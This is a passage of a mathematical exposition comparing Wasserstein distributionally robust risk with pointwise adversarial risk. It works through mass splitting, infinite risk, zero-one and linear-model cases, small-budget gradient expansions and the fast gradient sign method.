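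The argument that made $V$ concave also fails for $p=\infty$. If one plan moves mass by at most $r_1$ and another by at most $r_2$, their mixture can move some mass by as much as the larger of the two, rather than their average. Adversarial risk can therefore jump as $\varepsilon$ grows. Suppose all the mass sits at 0, and the loss is 1 for $x\ge1$ and 0 elsewhere. The adversarial risk is 0 for $\varepsilon<1$ and 1 for $\varepsilon\ge1$. At $p=2$, the adversary can move a share $\varepsilon^2$ of the mass to 1, so the robust risk rises continuously as $\varepsilon^2$ until it reaches 1.

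### Mass splitting

In this last example the adversary has to split mass. With ε = 0.5 and $p=2$, the budget is 0.25, and moving all the mass from 0 to 1 would require 1. The adversary can move a quarter of the mass and get an expected loss of 1/4, whereas an adversary that must keep the mass together gets nothing. In the dual formula, the optimal multiplier is 1, at which staying and moving are equally good. At any higher multiplier all the mass stays, which leaves the budget unused, and at any lower one all of it moves, which exceeds the budget. The adversary therefore uses the budget exactly by leaving some of the mass at 0 and moving the rest to 1.

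Gao and Kleywegt prove that for a sample of $n$ points, if a worst-case distribution exists, there is one in which at most one point is split, into two parts, so there are at most $n+1$ destinations. They first obtain a worst-case distribution in which each point has at most two destinations, then hold these destinations fixed and choose the shares of mass by linear programming.

An exchange argument shows that the adversary never needs to split more than one point. Suppose it splits two points, each between a nearer and a farther destination. It can shift some of the first point's mass outwards and some of the second's inwards, keeping the total transport cost the same. The expected loss changes in proportion to the amount shifted, so either this shift or its reverse does not lower the loss. The adversary can continue in that direction until one destination is empty and its point is no longer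 split. It can repeat this until at most one split point remains.

Le, Dao and colleagues (2025) use the same count in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, in a method for attacking image classifiers. They first collect a finite list of candidate destinations for each image, then choose how much mass to send to each. This is a linear program with $n$ constraints that keep each image's total mass fixed, plus one for the shared budget. Such a program has an optimal solution in which the number of destinations receiving mass is at most the number of constraints, $n+1$. For $p=\infty$, they replace the shared constraint with a ban on candidates farther away than ε. The program then separates into one problem per image, and $n$ destinations are enough.

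Forbidding splitting costs the adversary little when the sample is large. Staib and Jegelka's Lemma 3.1 considers a loss that is $L$-Lipschitz in the input, which means that moving an input by a distance $r$ changes the loss by at most $Lr$. Let OPT be the robust risk over the p-Wasserstein ball and MIX the largest expected loss when every point moves as a whole. Then

$$\text{MIX}\ \ge\ \text{OPT}-\frac{LD}{n},$$

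where $D$ bounds how far a single point moves. The reason is that only one point, with mass $1/n$, is ever split, so the adversary loses at most part of the gain on that point by keeping it together. For images with pixel values from 0 to 1, $D$ is at most 1 in the maximum norm and the error is at most $L/n$.

If the inputs are unbounded and $p>1$, the budget itself limits the error. Suppose a share $q$ of the split point goes to the farther of its two destinations, at distance $D_1$. This part of the plan uses $qD_1^p/n$ of the total budget $\varepsilon^p$, so $qD_1\le\varepsilon n^{1/p}$. Sending all the mass to the nearer destination loses at most $2LqD_1/n$, which is at most $2L\varepsilon/n^{1-1/p}$. This bound shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ at $p=2$ but doesn't shrink at $p=1$, so in that case $D$ has to be bounded by some property of the loss or the input space.

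The lemma simplifies a result of Gao and Kleywegt, who let the adversary divide each point into $K$ equal parts. Their error bound is $K$ times smaller and also covers discontinuous losses. For a loss between 0 and 1, such as the zero-one loss, keeping every point whole reduces the worst-case risk by at most $1/n$. They also show that splitting is unnecessary if the loss is concave and the input space is convex. The adversary can then send each point to the average of its destinations, which uses no more of the budget and gives at least as high a loss.

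### When the robust risk is infinite

At $p=1$ the robust risk in the three-point example is infinite. The adversary can take some of the mass at 3 and send it a distance $D$ to the right. Since the mean distance may be 0.5, it can do this with an amount $0.5/D$ of the total mass. The expected loss then rises by

$$\frac{0.5}{D}\big((3+D)^2-3^2\big)=3+0.5D,$$

which grows without limit even though the mass that moves shrinks to nothing.

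| Distance $D$ | Share of the total mass that moves | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 11.3 |
| 100 | 0.5% | 56.3 |
| 1,000 | 0.05% | 506.3 |

At $p=2$ the adversary can move only $0.25/D^2$ of the mass a distance $D$. This raises the expected loss by $0.25+1.5/D$, which stays bounded as $D$ grows.

Whether the adversary can exploit distant points depends on how fast the loss grows compared with the cost of reaching them. Gao and Kleywegt measure this by the growth rate

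$$\kappa=\limsup_{d(z,z_0)\to\infty}\frac{\ell(z)-\ell(z_0)}{d(z,z_0)^p},$$

which does not depend on the reference point $z_0$. At any price below κ, the adversary profits from moving mass ever farther away, so the right price is at least κ. If κ is infinite, no price is high enough and the robust risk is infinite for every $\varepsilon>0$. For the loss $x^2$, κ is infinite at $p=1$, equal to 1 at $p=2$ and zero for larger $p$.

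If a loss grows like the $q$th power of the distance, its worst-case risk is finite only when $p\ge q$, and Gao and colleagues assume this for their finite-p formula. In *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025) study linear predictors with $p=1$. They assume a Lipschitz loss, partly because the worst-case risk is infinite for losses that grow faster than linearly.

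The case where κ is finite but positive is more delicate, because the robust risk can be finite without any distribution attaining it. Gao and Kleywegt give an example on the half-line $[0,\infty)$ with all the nominal mass at 0, $p=1$ and the loss $\max(0,x-a)$ for some $a>0$. Sending a share η of the mass to $\varepsilon/\eta$ costs exactly ε. For small η, it gives an expected loss of

$$\eta\Big(\frac{\varepsilon}{\eta}-a\Big)=\varepsilon-\eta a,$$

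which tends to ε as η goes to zero. No distribution in the ball reaches ε, because wherever $x$ is positive the loss is strictly below the distance moved. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019) also gives an example at $p=1$ in which the adversary approaches a worst-case risk of ε but never attains it.

In Gao and Kleywegt's example, the robust risk is ε for every $a$, even if the loss is zero up to a distance of a million, but the adversarial risk is 0 whenever $\varepsilon\le a$. The robust risk over a 1-Wasserstein ball can therefore depend on a model's behaviour very far from any data, even though that behaviour does not affect the adversarial risk.

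The infinite values do not arise for image classifiers, because pixel values are bounded and Gao and Kleywegt's convention sets κ to zero in that case. Even on unbounded inputs, the cross-entropy loss of an ordinary ReLU network grows at most linearly, so κ is finite at $p=1$.

### The limit as p grows

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* studies the limit $p\to\infty$ by dividing the budget constraint by $\varepsilon^p$. Moving a unit of mass a distance $D$ then uses $(D/\varepsilon)^p$ times the budget, which grows exponentially with $p$ if $D>\varepsilon$. For a move 10% longer than $\varepsilon$, this factor is 1.21 at $p=2$, 2.59 at $p=10$ and 117 at $p=50$. Moves shorter than $\varepsilon$ use almost none of the budget when $p$ is large. As $p$ grows, the adversary therefore has less and less reason to move one point a shorter distance so that it can move another farther.

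The three-point example shows the moves becoming equal and the robust risk approaching the adversarial risk:

| Order $p$ | Moves from 0, 1 and 3 | Robust risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No optimal plan | ∞ |
| 2 | 0, 0.27, 0.82 | 5.41 |
| 4 | 0.25, 0.45, 0.61 | 5.08 |
| 10 | 0.42, 0.49, 0.54 | 4.97 |
| ∞ | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 4.92 |

The point at 0 does not move when $p=2$, but it moves when $p=4$ because the penalty for moving it a distance $\delta$ is then $\lambda\delta^4$, which is less than the gain of $\delta^2$ if $\delta$ is small enough.

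The robust risk does not always tend to the adversarial risk as $p$ grows. Although $W_p$ tends to $W_\infty$ for every fixed pair of distributions, the worst distribution in the ball changes with $p$. In the earlier example with all the mass at 0, ε = 0.5 and a loss of 1 for $x>0.5$ and 0 elsewhere, the adversarial risk is 0. At any finite $p$, the adversary can move nearly all the mass to a point just beyond 0.5 and stay within the budget by leaving the small remainder at 0. The robust risk is therefore 1 at every finite $p$, so its limit is also 1.

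A short calculation identifies the limit for any loss between 0 and some number $B$. Take a radius $r$ slightly larger than ε. Under any plan within the budget, the share of mass that moves farther than $r$ is at most $(\varepsilon/r)^p$, since otherwise this mass alone would exceed the budget. The rest moves by at most $r$, so its contribution to the expected loss is at most the adversarial risk at radius $r$. Hence

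$$R_{p,\varepsilon}\ \le\ R_r+B\Big(\frac{\varepsilon}{r}\Big)^p.$$

For $r=1.1\varepsilon$, the factor multiplying $B$ is 0.83 at $p=2$, 0.39 at $p=10$ and less than 0.01 at $p=50$. For every $r>\varepsilon$, the last term vanishes as $p$ tends to infinity, so the limit of the robust risk is at most $R_r$.

In the other direction, the adversary can take a plan that moves mass by at most $r$, apply it to a share $(\varepsilon/r)^p$ of every point's mass and leave the rest in place. This costs at most $\varepsilon^p$. As $r$ falls to ε, the share tends to 1, so the robust risk at every finite $p$ is at least the limit of $R_r$ as $r$ falls to ε. Combining the two bounds gives

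$$\lim_{p\to\infty}R_{p,\varepsilon}=\lim_{r\downarrow\varepsilon}R_r.$$

As $p$ grows, the robust risk tends to the adversarial risk at ε exactly when adversarial risk does not jump just above ε. It does not jump there if the loss is upper semicontinuous on a closed subset of $\mathbb{R}^m$. As $r$ falls to ε, the worst points within distance $r$ of an input have a limit point within distance ε, and the loss there is at least the limit of the worst losses. For other bounded losses, adversarial risk can jump at only countably many radii, because it never falls as the radius grows.

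On a sample, the same conclusion holds for an unbounded, non-negative loss that grows no faster than some power $q$ of the distance. Once $p>q$, the mass that moves farther than $r$ contributes at most a constant times $(\varepsilon/r)^p$ to the expected loss. Some limit on growth is necessary. If all the mass is at 0 on the real line and the loss is $e^x$, for example, the adversarial risk is $e^\varepsilon$, but the robust risk is infinite at every finite $p$.

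## Solved cases: zero-one loss, linear models and small budgets

In a few cases, one can write down the worst-case risk at several orders $p$ and compare the results. For the zero-one loss, the risk depends only on how far each example is from an error. For linear models, it depends on the margins or residuals and on one norm of the weights. For other smooth losses, the gradients at the data give a good approximation when ε is small.

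### Zero-one loss as a knapsack problem

Under the zero-one loss, the adversary gains only by moving a correctly classified input to one that the classifier gets wrong, and every such input gains it the same amount. The only relevant property of an example is therefore its distance to misclassification $D$, the distance from its input to the nearest input that the classifier gets wrong for the same label. Examples that the classifier already gets wrong have $D=0$.

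At $p=\infty$ the adversary succeeds on every example with $D\le\varepsilon$, so the adversarial risk is the share of such examples. At finite $p$, sending a unit of mass to its nearest error costs $D^p$, and the adversary has a total budget of $\varepsilon^p$. If $v_i$ is the amount of mass that it sends from example $i$ to an error, its problem on a sample of $n$ points is

$$\max_{v}\ \sum_{i=1}^n v_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad 0\le v_i\le\frac1n,\qquad \sum_{i=1}^n D_i^p\,v_i\le\varepsilon^p.$$

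In *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity*, Ho-Nguyen and Wright (2021) derive this problem from the dual formula and identify it as a fractional knapsack problem, in which one fills a bag of limited capacity with items that can be cut into pieces. Here all the items have the same value but different weights, so it is best to take the lightest first and cut the last one to fit. They bound the mean of a general transport cost, and choosing the $p$th power of the distance as the cost gives the p-Wasserstein ball.

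Suppose a classifier gets ten examples right, at distances 0.5, 1, 1.5, ..., 5 from an error, and let ε = 1. At $p=2$, the squared distances moved can sum to at most 10. Moving the four nearest examples to an error uses $0.25+1+2.25+4=7.5$. Moving the fifth requires 6.25, so the remaining 2.5 is enough to move 40% of its mass, and the worst-case error is 44%.

| Order $p$ | Examples that the adversary turns into errors | Worst-case error |
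|---|---|---|
| ∞ | The nearest 2 | 20% |
| 4 | The nearest 3 and 24% of the next | 32.4% |
| 2 | The nearest 4 and 40% of the next | 44% |
| 1 | The nearest 5 and 83% of the next | 58.3% |

The 20% includes the example at distance exactly 1. If the classifier were correct on its decision boundary, the error at $p=\infty$ would be 10%, but the other values would stay the same.

Adversarial risk depends only on how many examples are within ε, not on how far away the others are. If the third example were at distance 1.01 instead of 1.5, the error at $p=\infty$ would still be 20%, but the error at $p=2$ would rise to 46%, because the adversary could use the budget no longer needed for the third example on the fifth.

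The worst-case errors for different Wasserstein orders $p$ differ most at small radii when many examples lie close to the boundary. Suppose the distance $D$ is uniform between 0 and 5. If all the mass within distance $R$ of an error moves to that error, the mean $p$-th power of the distance moved is $R^{p+1}/(5(p+1))$. Setting this equal to $\varepsilon^p$ determines $R$, and the worst-case error is $R/5$.

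| Radius ε | $p=\infty$ | $p=2$ | $p=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2% | 10.6% | 20% |
| 0.01 | 0.2% | 2.3% | 6.3% |

The error is proportional to ε at $p=\infty$, to $\varepsilon^{2/3}$ at $p=2$ and to $\varepsilon^{1/2}$ at $p=1$. The mass closest to the decision boundary has to move only a very short distance to be misclassified, so even a tiny shared budget produces many errors.

### Margins and the choice of classifier

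Classifiers also rank differently under the two kinds of adversary. Let η be the smallest distance to misclassification among the examples that a classifier gets right. If $p=1$ and $\varepsilon\le\eta/n$, the adversary can move at most the nearest such example far enough to be misclassified, so the worst-case error is the error on the unaltered sample plus $\varepsilon/\eta$. In the ten-point sample with ε = 0.04, this is $0.04/0.5=8\%$. A classifier whose nearest example is at distance 0.8 would have a worst-case error of 5%. Both classifiers have an adversarial risk of 0 at this radius, so adversarial risk does not distinguish between them.

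Ho-Nguyen and Wright prove that, for small enough ε, minimising the 1-Wasserstein robust risk selects a maximum-margin classifier, meaning one with the largest η among the classifiers that make the fewest errors on the sample. With $n$ equally weighted examples, their proof requires ε to be less than that largest η divided by $n$, which is a very small radius for a large data set.

For larger radii they characterise the best classifier by its conditional value-at-risk, a finance term for the average over the worst share of outcomes. If ρ is the lowest achievable worst-case error, the best classifier maximises the mean distance to misclassification over the nearest share ρ of the examples. For any classifier whose worst-case error ρ is below 1, ρ times the mean distance over its nearest share ρ equals ε. At $p=1$ in the ten-point sample, the nearest 58.3% of the mass has a mean distance of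 1.71, and $0.583\times1.71\approx1$.

### Linear classifiers

Let the labels be −1 and 1, and let a linear classifier predict the sign of $\beta^\top x$. The margin of an example is $m=y\,\beta^\top x$, which is positive if the prediction is correct. Moving the input by δ changes the margin by $y\,\beta^\top\delta$. The absolute value of this change is at most $\|\beta\|_*\|\delta\|$, where $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the dual norm, and some direction of δ attains this bound. The dual norm of β is the sum of the absolute weights if perturbations are measured in the maximum norm, and the Euclidean norm of β if they are measured in the Euclidean norm.

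An example with a positive margin is therefore at distance $m/\|\beta\|_*$ from an error. If the loss is a function $\varphi(m)$ that never increases with the margin, an adversary that may move each input by ε reduces every margin by $\varepsilon\|\beta\|_*$:

$$R_\varepsilon=\mathbb{E}\big[\varphi(m-\varepsilon\|\beta\|_*)\big].$$

At $p=1$, the same dual norm appears in a penalty added to the ordinary risk. Theorem 1 of Gao and colleagues gives

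$$R_{1,\varepsilon}=\mathbb{E}[\varphi(m)]+\varepsilon L\|\beta\|_*$$

if φ is $L$-Lipschitz and its slope approaches this maximum steepness far from zero. The robust risk can't be higher, because moving an input by a distance $t$ raises its loss by at most $L\|\beta\|_*t$, and the mean of $t$ is at most ε. To get close to this bound, the adversary sends a small share of the mass very far, as in the last section, in the direction that lowers the margin fastest. The loss of this mass rises by nearly $L\|\beta\|_*$ per unit of distance, so the expected loss rises by nearly $L\|\beta\|_*\varepsilon$.

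As stated, their theorem requires the slope to approach $L$ in both directions. The hinge loss $\max(0,1-m)$, one of their examples, doesn't meet this condition, because its slope is −1 for negative margins and 0 for large positive ones. The formula is still correct for the hinge loss, because the argument above only needs the loss to keep rising at a rate close to $L$ in one direction.

Suppose two examples have margins 3 and 0.5, with $\|\beta\|_*=1$ and ε = 1. Their hinge losses are 0 and 0.5, so the ordinary risk is 0.25.

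| Order $p$ | Distances moved | Margins afterwards | Losses | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∞ | 1, 1 | 2, −0.5 | 0, 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0, 1.41 | 3, −0.91 | 0, 1.91 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 0, 2 | 3, −1.5 | 0, 2.5 | 1.25 |

The first example has to move by more than 2 before its loss starts to rise. The pointwise adversary can't move it that far and can't transfer the unused distance to the second example. An adversary with a shared budget uses all of it to move the second example.

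With two-class cross-entropy, $\log(1+e^{-m})$, the ordinary risk of these two examples is 0.26. The worst-case risk is 0.55 at $p=\infty$ and 1.26 at $p=1$, but no distribution attains the value at $p=1$ because the slope of this loss is always smaller in magnitude than its Lipschitz constant. Both formulas also assume that inputs can move freely, so they give only upper bounds if pixel values must stay between 0 and 1.

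Zero-one loss is not Lipschitz, but the distance formula leads to a similar penalty for it. The dual formula for the worst-case error at $p=1$ is

$$\min_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{\lambda\varepsilon+\mathbb{E}\Big[\max\Big(0,\ 1-\lambda\,\frac{\max(0,m)}{\|\beta\|_*}\Big)\Big]\Big\}.$$

Rescaling β does not change any prediction, so we can choose the scale that makes $\|\beta\|_*$ equal to λ. The training problem then becomes

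$$\min_\beta\Big\{\varepsilon\|\beta\|_*+\mathbb{E}\big[\max\big(0,\,1-\max(0,m)\big)\big]\Big\}.$$

The second term is the ramp loss, which equals 1 for negative margins, falls linearly to 0 at margin 1 and stays at 0 for larger margins. For other finite $p$, the same substitution gives a penalty of $\varepsilon^p\|\beta\|_*^p$ and the loss $\max(0,1-\max(0,m)^p)$.

The ramp loss never exceeds 1, whereas the hinge loss of a badly misclassified example can be arbitrarily large. In experiments by Ho-Nguyen and Wright, training with the ramp loss was more robust to wrong labels than training with the hinge loss. The ramp-loss problem isn't convex, so gradient descent could stop at a poor solution. In their tests it appeared to reach the global minimum, and they prove that the global minimum is the only stationary point for a class of spherically symmetric distributions.

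### Linear regression

In regression with squared loss, let $r=y-\beta^\top x$ be the residual, and suppose again that only inputs can move. Moving an input by a distance $t$ changes the prediction by at most $t\|\beta\|_*$, so it raises the squared error from $r^2$ to at most $(|r|+t\|\beta\|_*)^2$. At $p=\infty$ every input moves by ε, and the adversarial risk is

$$R_\varepsilon=\mathbb{E}\big[(|r|+\varepsilon\|\beta\|_*)^2\big]=\mathbb{E}[r^2]+2\varepsilon\|\beta\|_*\,\mathbb{E}|r|+\varepsilon^2\|\beta\|_*^2.$$

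At $p=2$ the adversary chooses distances $t$ whose root mean square is at most ε. By the triangle inequality for root mean squares,

$$\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[(|r|+t\|\beta\|_*)^2\big]}\ \le\ \sqrt{\mathbb{E}[r^2]}+\|\beta\|_*\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[t^2]}\ \le\ \sqrt{\mathbb{E}[r^2]}+\varepsilon\|\beta\|_*.$$

Both inequalities become equalities if the adversary moves each input in proportion to its residual. (If every residual is zero, it can move all inputs by ε.) Squaring gives

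$$R_{2,\varepsilon}=\Big(\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[r^2]}+\varepsilon\|\beta\|_*\Big)^2=\mathbb{E}[r^2]+2\varepsilon\|\beta\|_*\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[r^2]}+\varepsilon^2\|\beta\|_*^2.$$

*Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training* derives the same formula for the Euclidean norm from the dual. The two risks differ only in the middle term, which contains the mean absolute residual at $p=\infty$ and the root mean square residual at $p=2$. For Gaussian residuals with mean zero, the mean absolute value is about 80% of the root mean square. The gap is wider if a few residuals are much larger than the rest.

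For two examples with residuals 0.5 and 3.5, the mean squared residual is 6.25, the mean absolute residual is 2 and the root mean square is 2.5. With $\|\beta\|_*=1$ and ε = 1, the risk is $6.25+4+1=11.25$ at $p=\infty$ and $6.25+5+1=12.25$ at $p=2$. The adversary reaches the higher value by moving the first input by 0.2 and the second by 1.4.

At orders below 2 the robust risk is infinite unless β is zero, as for the loss $x^2$ in the last section. For the remaining orders, Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro (2026), in *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training*, prove that

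$$R_{p,\varepsilon}=\max_{t_1,\dots,t_n\ge0}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(|r_i|+t_i\|\beta\|_*\big)^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n t_i^p\Big)^{1/p}\le\varepsilon.$$

For $p\ge2$, the adversary never needs to split an example's mass in this problem, because the squared error is a concave function of the budget $t_i^p$ used on that example. Moving the whole example a single distance is at least as good for the adversary as moving parts of it different distances with the same total budget.

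### Adversarially trained regression and the square-root lasso

Minimising $R_{2,\varepsilon}$ is the same as minimising its square root, $\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[r^2]}+\varepsilon\|\beta\|_*$. With the maximum norm on inputs, $\|\beta\|_*$ is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. The estimator is then the square-root lasso, which statisticians use to find regressions with few nonzero coefficients. The corresponding estimator at $p=\infty$ is adversarially trained linear regression. Stefansson and colleagues show that these two estimators and those for all $p$ in between share several properties.

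They assume that the labels follow $y_i=x_i^\top\beta^*+e_i$ with true coefficients $\beta^*$ and Gaussian noise $e_i$. They measure error as the mean squared difference between the fitted values and the true values $x_i^\top\beta^*$ on the sample. If the inputs are bounded and ε is of order $\sqrt{(\log d)/n}$ for $d$ coefficients, this error is of order $1/\sqrt n$ with high probability. With the maximum norm, it improves to order $1/n$ if $\beta^*$ has few nonzero entries and the inputs meet a restricted eigenvalue condition, which rules out certain strong correlations between input coordinates. Earlier authors had proved these rates for $p=2$ and $p=\infty$ separately.

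One can choose ε without knowing how noisy the labels are. The error bounds require

$$\varepsilon\ >\ \frac{2\,\big\|\frac1n\sum_i e_i x_i\big\|}{\big(\frac1n\sum_i|e_i|^q\big)^{1/q}},\qquad\frac1p+\frac1q=1,$$

and doubling the noise doubles both the numerator and the denominator. The denominator is the root mean square of the noise at $p=2$ and its mean absolute value at $p=\infty$. For Gaussian noise and a large sample, the smallest permitted ε is therefore about 25% higher for adversarial training than for the square-root lasso.

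In simulations at orders 2, 3, 6 and ∞, the errors fell at the predicted rates. But the theorems give only upper bounds, and Stefansson and colleagues leave open whether the choice of $p$ greatly affects accuracy on some data.

The estimators differ in how they respond to ε. Write $X$ for the matrix with the inputs as rows and $\mathbf{y}$ for the vector of labels. If ε is large enough, the best coefficients are all zero. If there are more coefficients than examples and the rows of $X$ are linearly independent, many choices of β fit the sample exactly, and for small enough ε the best β is the exact fit with the smallest dual norm. The second row of the table uses a vector α that maximises $\alpha^\top\mathbf{y}$ subject to $\|X^\top\alpha\|\le1$. If several vectors do so, it uses the one that gives the highest threshold.

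| Solution | At $p=2$, optimal for | At $p=\infty$, optimal for |
|---|---|---|
| All coefficients zero | $\varepsilon\ge\dfrac{\Vert X^\top\mathbf{y}\Vert}{\sqrt n\,\Vert\mathbf{y}\Vert_2}$ | $\varepsilon\ge\dfrac{\Vert X^\top\mathbf{y}\Vert}{\Vert\mathbf{y}\Vert_1}$ |
| Exact fit with the smallest dual norm | $\varepsilon\le\dfrac{1}{\sqrt n\,\Vert\alpha\Vert_2}$ | $\varepsilon\le\dfrac{1}{n\,\Vert\alpha\Vert_\infty}$ |

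As ε grows, the 2-Wasserstein estimator keeps an exact fit at least as long as adversarial training does, and its coefficients all reach zero no later. Suppose we use the Euclidean norm and have two examples with labels 1 and 7, whose inputs are perpendicular unit vectors. The estimator at $p=2$ fits both labels exactly until ε reaches 0.707, where its coefficients jump to zero. With adversarial training ($p=\infty$), the exact fit is optimal only up to 0.505, and the coefficients don't all reach zero until 0.884.

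The exact fit stays optimal up to a larger budget at $p=2$ than at $p=\infty$, because leaving it adds the root mean square residual to the objective, which is never smaller than the mean absolute residual. For every order above 2, the threshold is the same as at $p=\infty$. When all residuals are zero, the adversary's best plan at these orders is to move every input by ε, as the pointwise adversary does, while at $p=2$ every plan that uses the whole budget is equally good.

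When there are more examples than coefficients, a small ε shrinks the least-squares coefficients. Bartl, Drapeau and colleagues (2021), in *Sensitivity Analysis of Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Problems*, calculate the first-order change at $p=2$. If the inputs are uncorrelated with mean zero and variance 1, each nonzero coefficient moves towards zero by ε times the root mean square residual under the maximum norm. Under the Euclidean norm, all coefficients shrink by the same proportion. At $p=\infty$, the mean absolute residual replaces the root mean square in the same calculation if the noise is symmetric and independent of the inputs. With Gaussian noise, adversarial training therefore shrinks the coefficients about 80% as much as the $p=2$ problem does.

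### Small budgets and the size of the gradient

For nonlinear models such as neural networks there is no exact formula of this kind, but a similar one holds approximately when ε is small. Let $g=\|\nabla_x\ell(x,y)\|_*$ be the dual norm of the loss gradient with respect to the input. If the adversary moves an input a short distance $t$ in the best direction, the loss rises by approximately $g\,t$. The adversary's problem is then to choose a distance for each example that maximises

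$$\mathbb{E}[g\,t]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\big(\mathbb{E}[t^p]\big)^{1/p}\le\varepsilon.$$

Hölder's inequality bounds the mean of a product by

$$\mathbb{E}[g\,t]\ \le\ \big(\mathbb{E}[g^q]\big)^{1/q}\big(\mathbb{E}[t^p]\big)^{1/p}\ \le\ \varepsilon\,\big(\mathbb{E}[g^q]\big)^{1/q},\qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1.$$

For $1<p<\infty$, equality holds when $t^p$ is proportional to $g^q$ and the adversary spends its whole budget. This determines how far each input moves:

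$$t=\varepsilon\,\frac{g^{\,q-1}}{\big(\mathbb{E}[g^q]\big)^{1/p}}.$$

The robust risk is therefore

$$R_{p,\varepsilon}=\mathbb{E}[\ell]+\varepsilon\,\big(\mathbb{E}[g^q]\big)^{1/q}+o(\varepsilon),$$

where $o(\varepsilon)$ is an error that becomes negligible compared with ε as ε tends to zero. At $p=\infty$ we have $q=1$, so the added risk is ε times the mean gradient norm, and every input moves by ε. At $p=2$ we have $q=2$, so the added risk is ε times the root mean square gradient norm, and each input moves in proportion to its own gradient norm.

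For example, in the regression with residuals 0.5 and 3.5, the gradient norm of the squared loss is $2|r|\,\|\beta\|_*$, which is 1 for the first point and 7 for the second.

| Order $p$ | Exponent $q$ | Distances moved | Added risk to first order |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∞ | 1 | ε, ε | 4ε |
| 4 | 4/3 | 0.61ε, 1.17ε | 4.39ε |
| 2 | 2 | 0.2ε, 1.4ε | 5ε |

The exact formulas are $6.25+4\varepsilon+\varepsilon^2$ at $p=\infty$ and $6.25+5\varepsilon+\varepsilon^2$ at $p=2$. The coefficient of $\varepsilon$ is the mean of 1 and 7 in the first formula and their root mean square, $\sqrt{(1+49)/2}=5$, in the second.

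If all examples have the same gradient norm, the first-order term is the same for every Wasserstein order above 1, so a shared budget gives the adversary no first-order advantage. The advantage grows with the spread of the gradient norms. Suppose 1% of images have gradient norm 1 and the rest have gradient norm 0. The mean is 0.01 and the root mean square is 0.1, so the 2-Wasserstein adversary adds ten times as much risk as the pointwise one.

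### How accurate the expansion is

The error depends on how quickly the gradient changes. Suppose inputs can move freely, and moving an input by a distance $t$ changes the gradient by at most $Ht$ in the dual norm. The linear approximation to the loss is then off by at most $Ht^2/2$. For $p\ge2$, the mean of $t^2$ is at most $\varepsilon^2$, so the expansion is off by at most $H\varepsilon^2/2$. In the regression example $H=2$, and the error is exactly $\varepsilon^2$.

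If the gradient changes by at most a multiple of $t^\kappa$ over a distance $t$, for some κ between 0 and 1, the error is of order $\varepsilon^{1+\kappa}$ for $p\ge1+\kappa$, as Gao and colleagues also show. *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training* states an error of order $\varepsilon^2$ for gradients that are continuous and change by a bounded amount over short distances, but this condition is too weak. If all the mass is at 0 and the loss is $|x|^{3/2}$, the gradient at 0 is zero and the adversarial risk is $\varepsilon^{3/2}$, which is much larger than $\varepsilon^2$ for small ε.

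Networks with ReLU units have gradients that jump. The expansion still holds on a finite sample for every $p>1$ if the loss is $L$-Lipschitz and differentiable at each data point. Near a data point, the linear approximation is then accurate. Mass that moves farther than some fixed distance $r$ adds at most

$$L\,\mathbb{E}\big[t\,\mathbf{1}\{t>r\}\big]\ \le\ \frac{L\,\mathbb{E}[t^p]}{r^{p-1}}\ \le\ \frac{L\varepsilon^p}{r^{p-1}}$$

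to the expected loss, which is negligible compared with ε as ε tends to zero.

At $p=1$ this bound is $L\varepsilon$, so long moves can matter however small ε is. If both examples in the hinge-loss case had margin 3, both gradients would be zero, and the adversarial risk would stay at 0 until ε exceeded 2. But the 1-Wasserstein robust risk would be ε for every positive ε, by the formula for linear classifiers. The correct coefficient of ε at $p=1$ is the largest average slope of the loss between a data point and any other point, which can exceed the largest gradient norm in the sample.

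### What the expansion implies for training

To first order, adversarial training minimises the ordinary risk plus ε times the mean gradient norm. Gao and colleagues point out that deep-learning researchers had already used gradient penalties as a heuristic, penalising the mean norm in adversarial training and the root mean square norm in generative adversarial networks.

Bartl and colleagues study the lowest robust risk that any choice of parameters can achieve. They prove that, for $1<p<\infty$ and under smoothness conditions, it rises with ε at the rate

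$$\min_{\theta^*}\ \big(\mathbb{E}\big[\|\nabla_x\ell(x,y;\theta^*)\|_*^q\big]\big)^{1/q},$$

where $\theta^*$ ranges over the minimisers of the ordinary risk. If the ordinary risk has only one minimiser, retraining against a small-budget adversary therefore does not reduce the robust risk to first order in ε. The parameters themselves can change by an amount proportional to ε, as in the regression example, but the resulting reduction in robust risk is smaller than any fixed multiple of ε once ε is small enough.

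When there are several minimisers, their gradient norms can differ, so the choice among them can change the robust risk to first order. This can matter for a model with enough parameters to fit its training data in many ways.

### The fast gradient sign method

The expansion also gives the direction of each move. In the maximum norm, every pixel may change by up to the same amount, so the adversary should raise each pixel whose partial derivative is positive and lower each pixel whose partial derivative is negative. At $p=\infty$ it uses the full distance ε on every image, which gives

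$$x'=x+\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x\ell(x,y)\big).$$

This is the fast gradient sign method, one of the first attacks on neural networks. *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks* (Bai, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) derives it as a special case of the first-order worst-case distribution. Projected gradient descent takes several smaller steps and projects the image back into its ε-ball after each one. It is the usual way to search for the worst perturbation in adversarial training.

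For a linear classifier with a non-increasing loss of the margin, a single step of the fast gradient sign method finds an exact worst point for any ε, provided that the gradient is nonzero and the inputs can move freely. The sign of each partial derivative stays the same along the path, so recomputing the direction is unnecessary. In a neural network, the signs can change after a short distance.

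Other choices of norm and order change the formula in different ways:

| Norm on inputs | Change to each image at $p=\infty$ | Change to each image at $p=2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum norm | $\varepsilon\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x\ell)$ | $\varepsilon\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x\ell)\,g/G$ |
| Euclidean norm | $\varepsilon\,\nabla_x\ell/g$ | $\varepsilon\,\nabla_x\ell/G$ |

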